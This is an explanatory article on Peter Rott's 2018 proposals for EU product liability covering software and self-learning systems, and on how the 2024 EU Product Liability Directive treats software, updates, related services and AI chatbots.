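# Peter Rott on product liability for software and AI, and the revised EU Directive

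## Peter Rott and the product liability rules of 1985

Product liability law makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. In the European Union it has been based since 1985 on the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or 1985 Directive. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but leaves each to pass its own statute to do so; Germany passed its Product Liability Act in 1989. Liability under these rules is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove that the producer was at fault. The 1985 Directive has no express rule on software. In 2018 Peter Rott, a German law professor, set out how the EU should change the directive to deal with software and with systems that continue learning after sale. Six years later the EU adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*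 (2024), or 2024 Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

The University of Oldenburg's *Latest news* (2026) lists Rott as Professor of Civil Law, Commercial and Economic Law, and Information Law since 1 November 2022. Before that he was a junior professor in Bremen and a professor in Kassel, and held posts abroad in Sheffield, Copenhagen and Ghent. The university's *Peter Rott appointed* gives his fields as European private law and consumer law, with a current focus on digitalisation law from the perspective of consumers and users. Consumer organisations commission much of his work. He has written opinions for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, on financial supervision (2023), legal-tech services (2024) and debt collection (2026). He has also co-written several studies for BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, including one in 2024 in which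 he covered questions of proof. The university's *Publications* page also lists reports for German ministries and the European Commission.

vzbv commissioned the 2018 opinion too, and published its 86 pages on 4 May of that year. Rott (2018), in *Rechtspolitischer Handlungsbedarf im Haftungsrecht, insbesondere für digitale Anwendungen* (roughly, "The need for reform of liability law, especially for digital applications"), asked what had to change from the consumer's perspective. He expressly left aside proposals to reduce producers' liability for the sake of innovation. The opinion is therefore a scholar's case for one side, and the producers' interests appear in it mainly where the existing law already protects them.

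### Why the producer pays without fault

Under ordinary tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract, a person who causes harm usually pays only if he was at fault. Someone hurt by a factory-made product would then have to show what went wrong inside the factory. The Council of the European Communities called liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern production.

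Rott's first reason for strict liability is that the producer can control the product's risks better than the user can. Strict liability also deters more strongly than liability for fault, so it gives the producer a reason to remove dangers beforehand and supports the EU's separate rules on product safety. Finally, a producer can insure against claims and recover the premiums through its prices. This spreads the loss over everyone who buys the product, while a person injured by it at least has a claim to compensation.

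The argument from control is strongest where one firm designs a thing and sells it finished. It needs more care where several firms supply the parts of a connected system, a difficulty Rott returns to repeatedly in his opinion.

### What a claim requires

Article 1 of the 1985 Directive sets out the basic rule that a producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product. Most of the remaining articles define "producer", "product", "defect" and "damage".

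The producer is the manufacturer of the finished product, of a component or of a raw material, and also any firm that puts its own name or trade mark on another firm's goods. Importers into the EU are liable in the same way. A shop or other supplier is liable only if nobody can identify the producer and the supplier does not name the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full sum from any one of them. Rott applies this to software that an outside firm writes for a manufacturer's device. If the software is defective, both firms are liable and settle the shares between themselves.

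A product is any movable thing, even after it has been built into another thing or into a house, and electricity also counts. The injured person need not have bought the product or even held it. In the *Veedfald* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2001, a Danish hospital had made a defective fluid for flushing a donated kidney before a transplant, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court treated the fluid as the hospital's product, although the patient never possessed it.

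Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so a printer is not defective merely because it fails to print. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use could reasonably be expected, and when the producer put it into circulation. As Rott reads the test, the standard is the average user at whom the product is aimed, and expected use includes foreseeable misuse. The producer's diligence is irrelevant, and compliance with an industry standard does not exclude liability, because such standards are only a minimum. Lawyers distinguish design defects, which affect every unit, from manufacturing defects in single units and from missing or inadequate instructions. Software faults are almost always design defects, because programming is part of design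 and only copying the program onto a carrier counts as manufacture.

The Directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property that the injured person mainly uses privately, but not purely financial loss. It covers property damage only above 500 euros, and it excludes damage to the defective product itself. If faulty software makes a self-driving car hit another car, the other car's owner can recover the damage to it. Rott and most German writers treat a car and its built-in software as one product, so the self-driving car's owner gets nothing under these rules for the damage to that car.

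Article 4 of the 1985 Directive requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This rule sets the burden of proof, which determines which party loses if a fact stays unproved. National law sets the standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it treats a fact as proved. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice held in its *Anastasia* judgment of 1970 that mere probability is insufficient and that the court needs a degree of certainty that silences doubt without excluding it altogether. English law requires only that the fact be more likely than not, so a claimant could win in London and lose in Berlin on the same evidence.

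In Rott's view, a claimant can prove a defect by establishing a malfunction and explaining that they did not cause it, even if the technical reason remains unknown. He cites a 2007 German ruling on a dehumidifier that had caught fire. Experts could no longer find the fault, but the court held that a product which ignites itself and its surroundings is defective.

### How the producer can escape

Once the claimant has proved these points, the producer is liable unless it proves one of the defences in Article 7 of the 1985 Directive:

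- It did not put the product into circulation.
- The defect probably did not exist at that time and arose later.
- It made the product neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of its business.
- The defect results from compliance with mandatory public rules.
- The state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect (the development-risk defence).
- It made only a component, and the defect lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

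To use the later-defect defence, the producer need only show that its account is probable, which is a lower standard than German courts apply to the claimant. The business defence is narrower than its name suggests. The hospital in *Veedfald* relied on it because public money paid for the treatment, but the Court of Justice rejected this argument, since a private hospital would have been liable on the same facts.

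The development-risk defence is the most disputed of the six. Some writers criticise it as a breach in the system of strict liability, others welcome it as a limit on risks that no producer could calculate, and member states may exclude it. The Court of Justice read it strictly in 1997. It held producers to the most advanced knowledge that was accessible anywhere, so neither industry practice nor a producer's own ignorance is an excuse. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in that case, said that research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal would not be accessible if it never left the region. Rott found that courts hardly ever accept the defence, and he saw no sign that software would change this.

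The claimant must also bring the claim within three years of the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. The claim expires ten years after the producer put the individual product into circulation, regardless of what the claimant knew.

### Full harmonisation

A member state that found these rules too hard on injured people could not simply change them in its own law. In three judgments of 25 April 2002, the Court of Justice held that the 1985 Directive is a measure of full harmonisation, which means that national law may be neither stricter nor laxer on the points it regulates, except where the text itself offers a choice. The Council of the European Communities had conceded in the preamble that harmonisation "cannot be total at the present stage", but the Court took that remark to concern only matters that the Directive does not regulate.

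The Court held that France could not limit two of the defences to producers who had monitored their products after sale. France and Greece had to restore the 500-euro threshold, which both had dropped. Denmark lost its case in 2007 for making suppliers liable like producers.

Full harmonisation also covers the burden of proof. Consumer associations had asked for the burden to be reversed when the EU was drafting the 1985 Directive, and the legislature deliberately refused. National parliaments therefore could not require software producers to prove that their programs were free of defects, however hard it was for a consumer to prove a defect.

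Member states had some freedom to set the standard of proof. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice considered a claim that a vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis, a link that medical research had neither established nor ruled out. French judges could infer both the defect and its causal role from serious, clear and consistent circumstantial evidence, such as a short interval between vaccination and illness and the absence of earlier cases in the family. However, they could not in effect shift the burden of proof to the producer. The Court added that a national rule accepting only scientific proof would also breach the Directive, because it would make claims excessively difficult or impossible. Rott concludes that some easing of proof was required. Extending the judgment to digital products in this way is plausible, though the Court considered only a vaccine.

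Other routes to compensation remained open. Article 13 leaves contract law, general tort law and certain older special regimes untouched, and the Court left the strict liability of service providers to the member states. Rott points out that national legislatures were therefore free to write their own strict liability rules for software only if it was not a product, because the Directive barred them from going further for products.

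### Where software did not fit

The 1985 Directive defines a product as a movable, and it was uncertain whether software, which has no physical form, qualified. Software inside a refrigerator or a car caused little difficulty because the appliance or vehicle is itself a movable. For a program sold on a disc or a USB stick, some German authors denied liability, arguing that its content is as incorporeal as wrong information in a book. Others replied that the Directive doesn't distinguish between a thing and the information stored in it. Most writers also counted downloaded software as a product, although it comes without a disc. Where the program runs on a provider's server and never reaches the customer, the prevailing opinion was that the customer receives a service, not a product.

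In 1989 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that it regarded software as a product, but such an answer does not bind a court, and by 2018 the Court of Justice had not ruled on the point. Rott thought the existing text already covered software, but wanted the legislature to say so because uncertainty keeps consumers from suing. In the preamble to their *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the 2024 Directive as it went to adoption, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that new technologies had caused legal uncertainty, in particular over the meaning of "product".

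The other difficulty was timing. Under the 1985 Directive, four things depend on when the producer put the product into circulation: the safety that people may expect, the later-defect defence, the state of knowledge for the development-risk defence, and the ten-year limit. In *O'Byrne* (2006), the Court of Justice held that this happens when the product leaves the manufacturing process and enters a marketing process in which it is on offer to the public. This is sensible for a kettle, because its maker has finished with it by then and what happens afterwards is mostly wear or the owner's doing.

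Makers often change their programs after sale. Rott argues that an update can count as a product with its own date, so a harmful update can still fall under the rules. It is harder to hold a maker liable for failing to provide an update. The Directive provides only for compensation, with no right to repairs or updates and no duty to monitor products after sale. A program that met the safety expectations of its year of release is therefore still not legally defective, even if new methods of attack have since made it dangerous and its maker does nothing. The German government's bill to carry out the reform, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), starts from the same weakness, since manufacturers can often still prevent defects through updates and connected digital services long after the product has left the factory.

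Self-learning systems can change in ways the manufacturer did not intend. Such a system can learn the behaviour that later causes an accident from its user or from other software, sometimes in a way that no human can reconstruct. The producer could then argue that the defect arose after sale. Rott argued that a system capable of learning something dangerous was defective from the start, but this was his interpretation, and the courts had not tested it. If a network of devices from different makers failed, the claimant also had to prove which product was defective, even though he could see only that the network had failed.

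### Chronology of the reform

- **2016:** The Commission publishes its plan for an evaluation of the 1985 Directive, with software, connected products, robots and autonomous systems among the subjects.
- **2018:** vzbv publishes Rott's opinion on 4 May, while the evaluation is under way. The evaluation finds the 1985 Directive effective and relevant on the whole but with shortcomings, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) reports.
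- **28 September 2022:** The Commission presents its draft of a new law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2022).
- **2024:** Parliament approves the text on 12 March and the Council in October. Both institutions sign it on 23 October, and it appears in the Official Journal on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. It enters into force on 8 December, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.
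- **25 February 2026:** The German government sends its bill to the Bundestag.
- **9 December 2026:** The deadline for national laws expires. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Parliament and Council corrected in May 2026; older summaries still give 9 December. Products from before that date stay under the rules of 1985.

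## What Rott proposed in 2018

Rott made ten proposals in the summary at the front of his opinion, but he did not think every difficulty needed new legislation. On many points he read the 1985 Directive as already favouring the consumer, and asked at most for a clearer text, because waiting for the courts to confirm his reading could take years. On proof, however, he thought the law left injured people in real difficulty and the legislature had to change it. He discussed self-learning systems at some length but proposed no special rule for them.

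### Software as a product

His first proposal was to name software in the definition of "product" and to state that the mode of supply makes no difference. He argued that this should apply to software built into a device, sold on a disc or USB stick, or downloaded.

Rott considered built-in software a fairly easy case because the device itself is a movable. A court only has to decide whether the device was defective when the producer released it.

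Rott rejected the comparison some authors had drawn between a faulty program on a disc and wrong information in a book. He argued that it overlooks the cases that matter, in which faulty control software makes a machine do damage with no human decision in between. Bad advice about edible mushrooms, by contrast, does harm only after someone has believed it and eaten the mushroom. He added that harmful information can also fall under the Directive, since producers are liable for wrong instructions.

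He then considered the injured person's position. If a car's brakes fail, it makes no difference to the driver whether the material or the code was to blame. If software were not a product, the driver would have to prove that the material had failed and not the program, which in Rott's view would undermine the protection the Directive is meant to give. The example shows why a line between material and code would be arbitrary. It is weaker as proof that a program sold separately is a "movable", because the software in a car is built in, and hardly anyone disputed that built-in software was covered.

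Rott argued that the word "movable" does not exclude downloaded software, because it serves only to separate products from land and buildings. A downloaded program also ends up on a laptop or another device, so the consumer holds a physical copy just as the buyer of a disc does. The German Civil Code's definition of a "thing" could not settle the matter, because EU law gives its terms their own meaning. Rott also thought courts should read the Directive as open to new technology, since it was written to distribute the risks of modern technical production fairly.

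Some authors wanted to exclude software written for a single customer. Rott rejected this too, because the Directive does not distinguish between mass production and single orders. The European Parliament had asked for such a limit in 1979, but the Directive did not include it.

As a fallback in case the EU did nothing, Rott proposed that the German legislature could name software as a product in its own product liability Act. If the Directive already covered software, this change would only confirm that, and if it did not, the Directive left Germany free to act.

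### Strict liability for digital services

Rott accepted the prevailing view that software running on a provider's server is a service, but pointed out that the provider is using a product. He read the *Veedfald* judgment, about defective kidney fluid, as suggesting that a program's maker is liable for its defects even if the injured person never possessed it. He wanted the Directive to say expressly that software remains a product when a third party operates it.

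This still left a gap. Suppose a company controls a home's heating remotely, using another firm's program, and the pipes freeze. The program may have been faulty, or the company may have operated it wrongly. Only the software producer is strictly liable, and the householder may be unable to show which happened.

Rott's second proposal was therefore a parallel strict liability for providers of digital services. The householder could claim from the heating company, which could then recover the money from the software producer if the program was at fault. Rott saw no difference for the consumer between harm from a digital product and harm from a digital service. He wanted a separate rule, at EU or national level, confined to software. In 1990 the Commission had proposed a directive on liability for services in general, which it withdrew in 1994, and Rott feared that reopening that debate would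 block the reform.

The main reason for strict liability is that the producer can control the risk, but this reason is weaker for a provider that cannot inspect the program it has bought. Rott relied on the provider's claim against the software producer to correct this, but that claim helps only if the producer can pay. He did not draft the rule or say what would make a service defective.

### What counts as a defect in software

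Rott thought the Directive's open definition of a defect was still suitable and proposed no change to it. In his view, people are entitled to expect software to work and above all to be safe from the day of its release. He held cheap and free programs to the same standard, noting that users often give personal data in return for them. A business that gives away updates or open-source software can also be liable if its activity as a whole is commercial. One German author had claimed in the 1980s that users expect software always to contain some errors, but another regarded this claim as an industry strategy for lowering expectations.

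A safe program must also withstand outside interference, including viruses and attacks on self-driving cars. The same applies to connected products that are supposed to influence each other. If a user adds another firm's software to a system, Rott treats the addition as a separate product, for which the system's producer is not liable. But the producer is liable if its system was less protected against corruption by such software than the state of science and technology allowed.

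Rott treated the standard for people as a minimum for autonomous systems. A self-driving car, for example, is defective if it departs from what traffic law requires of a driver. The standard is only a minimum because such systems are supposed to perform better than humans, though he did not say how much better.

### Systems that learn after sale

Rott argued that a court should ask which dangerous things a self-learning system was already capable of learning when it was released. Its programming had fixed the broad course of its development by then, even if nobody could predict the details. A producer could otherwise argue that whatever the system learned after sale is a later defect, for which the producer is not liable.

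Users are entitled to expect the producer to prevent the system from learning dangerous behaviour, even from foreseeable misuse. A household robot that learns a dangerous movement from the way children play with it was therefore defective from the start if the producer should have expected such play. The producer must also prevent the system from learning from the mistakes of other firms' products. The producer is not responsible if the user does something unforeseeably unusual or deliberately uses the system for a different purpose.

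Writing about ordinary tort law, some German authors argued that a producer should be liable for what a system learns only if the producer could have foreseen and prevented it. Rott replied that a producer already breaches its duty by releasing a system whose development it cannot control. On this view, the producer is at fault even if it could not foresee the particular accident. This is a demanding reading of what users may expect, and a court could choose a narrower one.

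His proposals for the Directive also left the decisive date unchanged. He looked to other areas of law to deal with producers who neglect dangers that appear after release.

### The development-risk defence

None of the ten proposals asks the EU to abolish the development-risk defence. Rott reported the dispute over it without calling for its removal.

German courts apply the defence only to design defects, while the English High Court refused in 2001 to limit it this way. Software producers could use the defence even under the German limit, because software faults are nearly always design defects, but they would still have to meet its strict conditions. A published scientific finding counts against the producer even if most scientists reject it, because the risk is then no longer unknown and the producer can do more research or take out insurance.

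Rott conceded that some developments in self-learning systems may be unforeseeable at the current state of knowledge. But in his view the defence does not allow a producer to release an immature product whose effects nobody can estimate and escape liability for it. He wrote in his interim conclusions that lack of experience with self-learning products cannot excuse the producer, because a product is unsafe if its producer releases it without knowing enough about how it will behave. In a footnote he mentioned an estimate that self-driving cars would need several hundred million kilometres of test drives.

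This argument treats the producer's ignorance as the defect. It is persuasive when the producer knows that it cannot predict the system, because the danger is then known. It is less certain when a producer has tested thoroughly and an unknown kind of failure still appears, which is the situation the defence was written for. Rott expected courts to stay as strict as they had been in the past, but his proposals would have kept the defence in the text, where producers could still invoke it.

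### Who must prove what

Rott focused mostly on proof. He preferred to reverse the burden of proof for digital products, so that the producer would have to prove that the product was safe when it was put into circulation. He drafted a sentence for Article 4 of the Directive to make this change.

Rott's model was the Commission's December 2015 proposal for a directive on contracts for digital content. Suppliers would have had to prove that the content matched the contract, with no time limit, because digital content does not wear out. Rott argued that the same reasoning applies to product liability. But governments in the Council were already moving towards a one-year limit, which some thought was still too long. The reasoning also fits a finished program better than a learning system, which, as Rott noted in his introduction, may have changed between the consumer's purchase and the damage.

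He also expected the reversed burden to solve the problem of networks with several producers, but he did not explain how. Part of the answer may be a German rule that he discussed elsewhere in the opinion. If several products are defective and nobody can establish which defect caused the damage, all their producers are liable. With the burden reversed, this rule would cover every producer that failed to prove its product safe.

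If the EU would not reverse the burden of proof, Rott wanted it to leave Article 4 unchanged, because the Court of Justice already allowed member states to make proof easier in other ways. In that case, he wanted Germany to lower its standard of proof from near-certainty to "more likely than not" for both the defect and the causal link. He considered the stricter standard incompatible with EU law if German courts applied it throughout product liability.

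Suppose a robotic lawnmower injures its owner, and everyone agrees that a particular software defect would explain the accident. If an expert puts the likelihood of that defect at 60 per cent, the owner receives nothing under the German test of near-certainty but full compensation, not 60 per cent of it, under Rott's test. If the expert's figure were 30 per cent, the owner would lose under both tests. With the burden of proof reversed, the owner would win even then, because a 70 per cent likelihood that the software was sound falls short of the near-certainty a German court requires. Reversing the burden is therefore a much larger change than lowering the standard.

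German law already accepted a lower standard of proof in some fields. To get compensation from the state for harm from a vaccination, a claimant only has to show that the vaccine probably caused it. Rott remarked that real-life experience with IT specialists did not support the assumption that events in a computer network are easier to trace than a vaccine's effects on the body. German courts also allow a claimant to rely on a typical course of events. He expected this to help little with software, because new kinds of failure keep appearing.

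A lower standard is of little use to someone who has no evidence at all, so Rott added a duty to keep records. He drew on several existing rules:

- Doctors must document treatment, and lenders must be able to prove that they informed a borrower and checked the borrower's ability to pay.
- In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice dealt with a contractor that had installed a backup program without checking that the transfer had worked. The customer lost data, and the court allowed the burden of proof to shift to the contractor.
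- Since 2017 German law has required cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when a technical fault occurs.

Rott proposed that each producer in a connected system should have to log the data streams from its own product. If an injured person claimed that the damage started in that product, the producer would have to present the logs to escape liability. The jurist Gerald Spindler had argued that a logging duty is unnecessary for standard software because an expert can examine another copy. Rott still thought the duty necessary for processes that take place only on the producer's side. An identical copy would also be poor evidence about a system that had learned from a particular user, which strengthens Rott's case.

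He was less consistent about the penalty for a producer that fails to keep records. In his summary, the producer must bear the burden of proof. Elsewhere, it only has to give a detailed account of the facts, which is a milder consequence in German procedure. The stronger version comes close to the reversal of the burden of proof that EU law barred national legislatures from enacting. Rott considered it permissible, and perhaps even required, because a producer could always protect itself by keeping the records.

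If all these measures failed, he could imagine making everyone who might have caused the damage jointly liable, for instance all producers of components that are meant to work together. He called this a paradigm shift and did not include it in the ten proposals. He also discussed giving autonomous systems legal personality and their own assets to pay damages. He insisted that this must never relieve producers of liability, because they would then have less reason to prevent defects.

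### The other seven proposals

The remaining proposals, in Rott's numbering, concern damage, time limits, insurance and German law:

4. The Directive should expressly protect the consumer's data. If software is a "movable", Rott argued, other software and data should count as "other property" that a defect can damage. A virus that wipes a disk without harming the disk itself would then lead to liability. Consumers who keep no backups could still lose much of their claim; in 2010 one German appeal court put the customer's share of responsibility at two thirds.
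5. The 500-euro threshold and the German cap of 85 million euros should go. The threshold often excludes claims for lost private data, and it does not keep small cases out of German courts, because claimants can sue under ordinary tort law instead. The cap limits a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. Most member states had none, and apparently no case had ever reached it.
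6. The ten-year limit should become much longer, perhaps 30 years, at least for products such as medicines and chemicals, whose harm can appear late. Rott expected no difficulty with the existing limit for digital products.
7. Producers should have to carry liability insurance. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse had sold breast implants with industrial silicone to about 300,000 women worldwide and became insolvent in 2011. France already required insurance, but the insurer paid only patients living in France, so such a duty helps only as far as the policy extends.
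8. German tort law should name data as a protected interest. Some courts treated the deletion of data as damage to property, while others refused because data are not things.
9. Product safety law and contract law should each contain an express duty to supply security updates.
10. A seller or lessor should be liable in contract for damage from defective goods without fault, and should not be able to exclude this liability. A German dealer who simply passes goods on has no duty to inspect them, so a buyer can rarely show fault.

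Rott's ninth proposal fills a gap that, on his reading, the Directive leaves after a product is sold. German tort law already requires producers to watch for dangers in products they have sold. In a 1986 case about a Honda motorcycle with another firm's handlebar fairing, the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to foreseeable combinations with other products, and Rott applied the same idea to third-party software. But the producer may be able to meet its duty with a warning, since a user who stops using the product is no longer in danger, so strictly speaking, tort law gives users no right to an update.

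Rott wanted product safety law to require a producer that discovers a security flaw to provide an update without waiting for an order from an authority. In contract law, he thought the duty should last for the product's usual lifetime. Breach of the safety rule could also support a claim for damages in Germany, but generally only for personal injury, because most product safety law protects only against such injury. He did not propose treating a missing update as a defect under the Directive.

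He returned to the subject in "Produkthaftung im Zeitalter der Digitalisierung" ("Product liability in the age of digitalisation"), a 19-page chapter in *Mensch – Technik – Umwelt* (2020), a volume in honour of Alexander Roßnagel. His list of publications also includes two short pieces from 2021 on the digitalisation of product safety law.

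## The 2024 Directive on software, updates and learning systems

Rott's first proposal was to name software in the definition of a product, and the EU has done so. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software beside electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as the design file for a 3D printer. The Directive does not define software, but the preamble in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Several important points about software appear only in the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the articles but is not itself binding.

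Under the 2024 Directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, supplied through the cloud, or run on the provider's own server as "software as a service". In 2018 Rott had accepted the prevailing view that a customer who uses a program on a provider's server receives a service. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, points out in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) that software written to order for a single customer is also a product.

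Article 2 exempts free and open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code in a public repository is therefore not liable for faults in it, but a firm that builds the code into its own product is. Supply also counts as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in return and uses them for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Wagner considers the exemption unnecessary because the Directive covers only commercial supply anyway.

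### Information and chatbots

According to the preamble, products do not include information, the content of media files and e-books, or "the mere source code of software". The last item is puzzling, since every program has source code. Wagner suggests limiting the exclusion to pure information, meaning what a reader learns from a file. This would preserve the 2021 *Krone* judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that wrong medical advice in a newspaper did not fall under the 1985 Directive.

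A chatbot is harder to classify because it is a program whose output is information. In April 2026 Wagner gave the Bundestag's legal affairs committee a written opinion on the German federal government's bill. He wrote that if a chatbot gave the advice from the *Krone* case, product liability would still not apply, even if the user fell ill. He argued that the concept of a defect is unsuitable for weighing freedom of information against the protection of a person's reputation and privacy.

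The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) distinguishes information that a system only displays from information that it generates. Suppose a social media platform shows a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice, in which a typing error has turned eight minutes into eight hours. The platform is no more liable for the resulting skin irritation than a newspaper would be. But if the platform's AI system generates the recipe, the system's functioning has caused the injury and the platform is liable as its manufacturer. The Institute, an independent organisation of European lawyers, reaches the same result where a badly trained system selects the one wrong recipe among many correct ones. It also regards a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user towards suicide as clearly a product.

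The Institute's distinction fits the preamble better, because a chatbot's answer is not the content of a stored file. Wagner's concern about fundamental rights is strongest where a statement damages someone's reputation, a harm the Directive does not cover, and much weaker where a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. But a chatbot's answer, like a book, does harm only when somebody acts on it, and Rott relied on this feature in 2018 to distinguish advice about mushrooms from control software. Even if the Court of Justice follows the Institute, a claimant must still show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm. How far a user's own decision breaks the causal link depends on national law.

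### Services connected to a product

The Directive does not cover services as such, but it does cover "related services", which are digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples are live traffic data for a navigation system, a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, and a voice assistant that operates other devices. Internet access does not count, although a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

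The Directive treats a related service as a component of the product. If the service is faulty and makes the product unsafe, the injured person can claim from both the product's manufacturer and the service provider, provided the manufacturer supplied the service or consented to it. Neither making a connection technically possible nor recommending a brand counts as consent. But if a manufacturer advertises a television as including a video application, it is liable for defects in that application even if the buyer has to download it from another firm's website.

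The 2024 Directive only partly meets Rott's call for strict liability of digital service providers. In his example, a company controls a home's heating remotely and the pipes freeze. If the heating system's manufacturer offers this service or has agreed to it, the Directive treats the service as a component, and the householder no longer has to show whether the program or its operation was at fault. If the householder hired an independent company without the manufacturer's consent, the gap Rott described may remain.

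Some providers are liable because what they offer is itself software. To distinguish software from services, the European Law Institute proposes asking who really uses the program, based on who chose it, decides when it runs, enters the data and first checks the result. A person who uploads a photograph to a skin-cancer app is its user, so the app is a product. If a hospital uses an AI system to examine tissue, the system is a product for which its developer is liable, while the hospital provides a service.

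A service provider that writes its own software might also be liable as the manufacturer of that software, just as the Danish hospital in *Veedfald* was liable for the kidney fluid it had made. The Institute is unsure whether the Court of Justice would extend that judgment to software closely interwoven with a service. Wagner thinks the EU may want to reconsider a separate directive on services, but asks whether the concept of a defect can work for them, a question Rott had not answered either.

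### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must still consider all the circumstances, and the Directive now lists several that matter mainly for software.

Under Article 7, whether a product is defective depends partly on the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, people may expect a manufacturer to design its software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. Rott similarly argues that courts should ask what a system was already capable of learning when it was released. His household robot, which learns a dangerous movement from children at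 play, would probably be defective under Article 7 too, since foreseeable use includes children's predictable misbehaviour. The Institute also concludes that the capacity to learn something dangerous can itself be the defect.

Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the product, for example in a smart home. The Institute reads this as including protection against corrupt data from other devices. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements too, so a product can be defective because it is open to attack. Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced if a hacker exploited the weakness.

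Wagner argues that the concept of a defect makes product liability less strict than its name suggests. A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the faulty unit with the manufacturer's specifications, but it needs another standard for a design defect. Ordinary people have no specific expectations of most products, and nobody is entitled to the greatest possible safety. In Wagner's view, the court therefore has to compare the cost of a further safety measure with the resulting reduction in risk, which is also how judges decide whether someone was negligent. The German Federal Court of Justice takes this approach to design defects, while the French Court of Cassation has rejected it for medicines. Because software faults are nearly always design defects, the choice of test affects most claims about software.

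The European Law Institute regards the question as open until the Court of Justice decides it. It proposes a reading under which software is defective if it carries a risk that people may reasonably expect it not to carry. A claimant would not need to examine the code or show that a safer version was possible. But the Institute urges caution, because some software errors are unavoidable and damage alone does not prove a defect.

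The two approaches could lead to different results for learning systems. Wagner holds that a manufacturer is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm, which is hard to reconcile with the preamble's statement on unexpected behaviour. A court could treat the general danger as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. Rott argued similarly about tort law in 2018, writing that releasing a system one cannot control is already a breach of duty.

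In his opinion on the German government's bill, Wagner also pointed out a contradiction between Articles 7 and 10 of the Directive. A product that lacks the safety required by law is defective under Article 7, but under Article 10 a breach of mandatory safety rules only leads the court to presume a defect, which the manufacturer may disprove. The bill copies the contradiction, which Wagner finds understandable because only the Court of Justice can resolve it.

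The essay collection *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* ("New European product liability") (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025) includes an introduction by Clemens Danda, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center. Danda sees a risk that manufacturers of AI systems with many possible uses could limit their liability by defining a system's purpose narrowly. He notes that product safety law often depends on the purpose the manufacturer has declared. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes an AI system's intended purpose can take over the original provider's responsibility. Article 7 of the 2024 Directive also takes account of reasonably foreseeable use.

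### Control after sale

Under Article 7, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after sale, courts now assess whether it was defective as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, rather than the date of release.

A manufacturer has control if it supplies components or updates, changes the product, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, even if it never does. The Directive added this ability to the Commission's draft, which covered only components, updates and changes that the manufacturer had authorised, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). It is less clear when control ends. The wording suggests that a manufacturer keeps control after announcing the end of support for a device if it can still send it updates.

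Wagner sees a single principle behind these rules, that liability rests with whoever controls the product. The maker of a connected car, for example, can change the car's behaviour overnight.

Article 11 still allows a manufacturer to escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to one of the following and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

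- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and either create a new hazard or increase the risk. According to the preamble, an AI system can substantially modify itself through continuous learning. The European Union treats the product as newly supplied from the time of the modification.

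A manufacturer that loses the defence is not automatically liable, because the claimant still has to establish a defect. Under Article 7(3), the release of an update does not prove that the previous version was defective.

### A device that nobody patches

Suppose a manufacturer sells a connected electric heater in 2027. Its software has a security hole, which researchers discover and publish in 2029. The manufacturer could send an update over the internet but never does. In 2030 a hacker uses the hole to disable the heater's temperature limit, and the heater starts a fire that injures the owner and destroys the furniture.

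Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer would have argued that the heater was as safe as anyone could expect in 2027. The owner could have replied that the hole was in the code from the start, but might well have lost. Under the 2024 Directive, the manufacturer still controls the heater, so the court can consider what people were entitled to expect after 2029. If it finds that the missing update made the heater defective, the manufacturer cannot rely on the heater's safety at the time of sale. The intruder's part in the fire does not reduce the owner's claim against the manufacturer.

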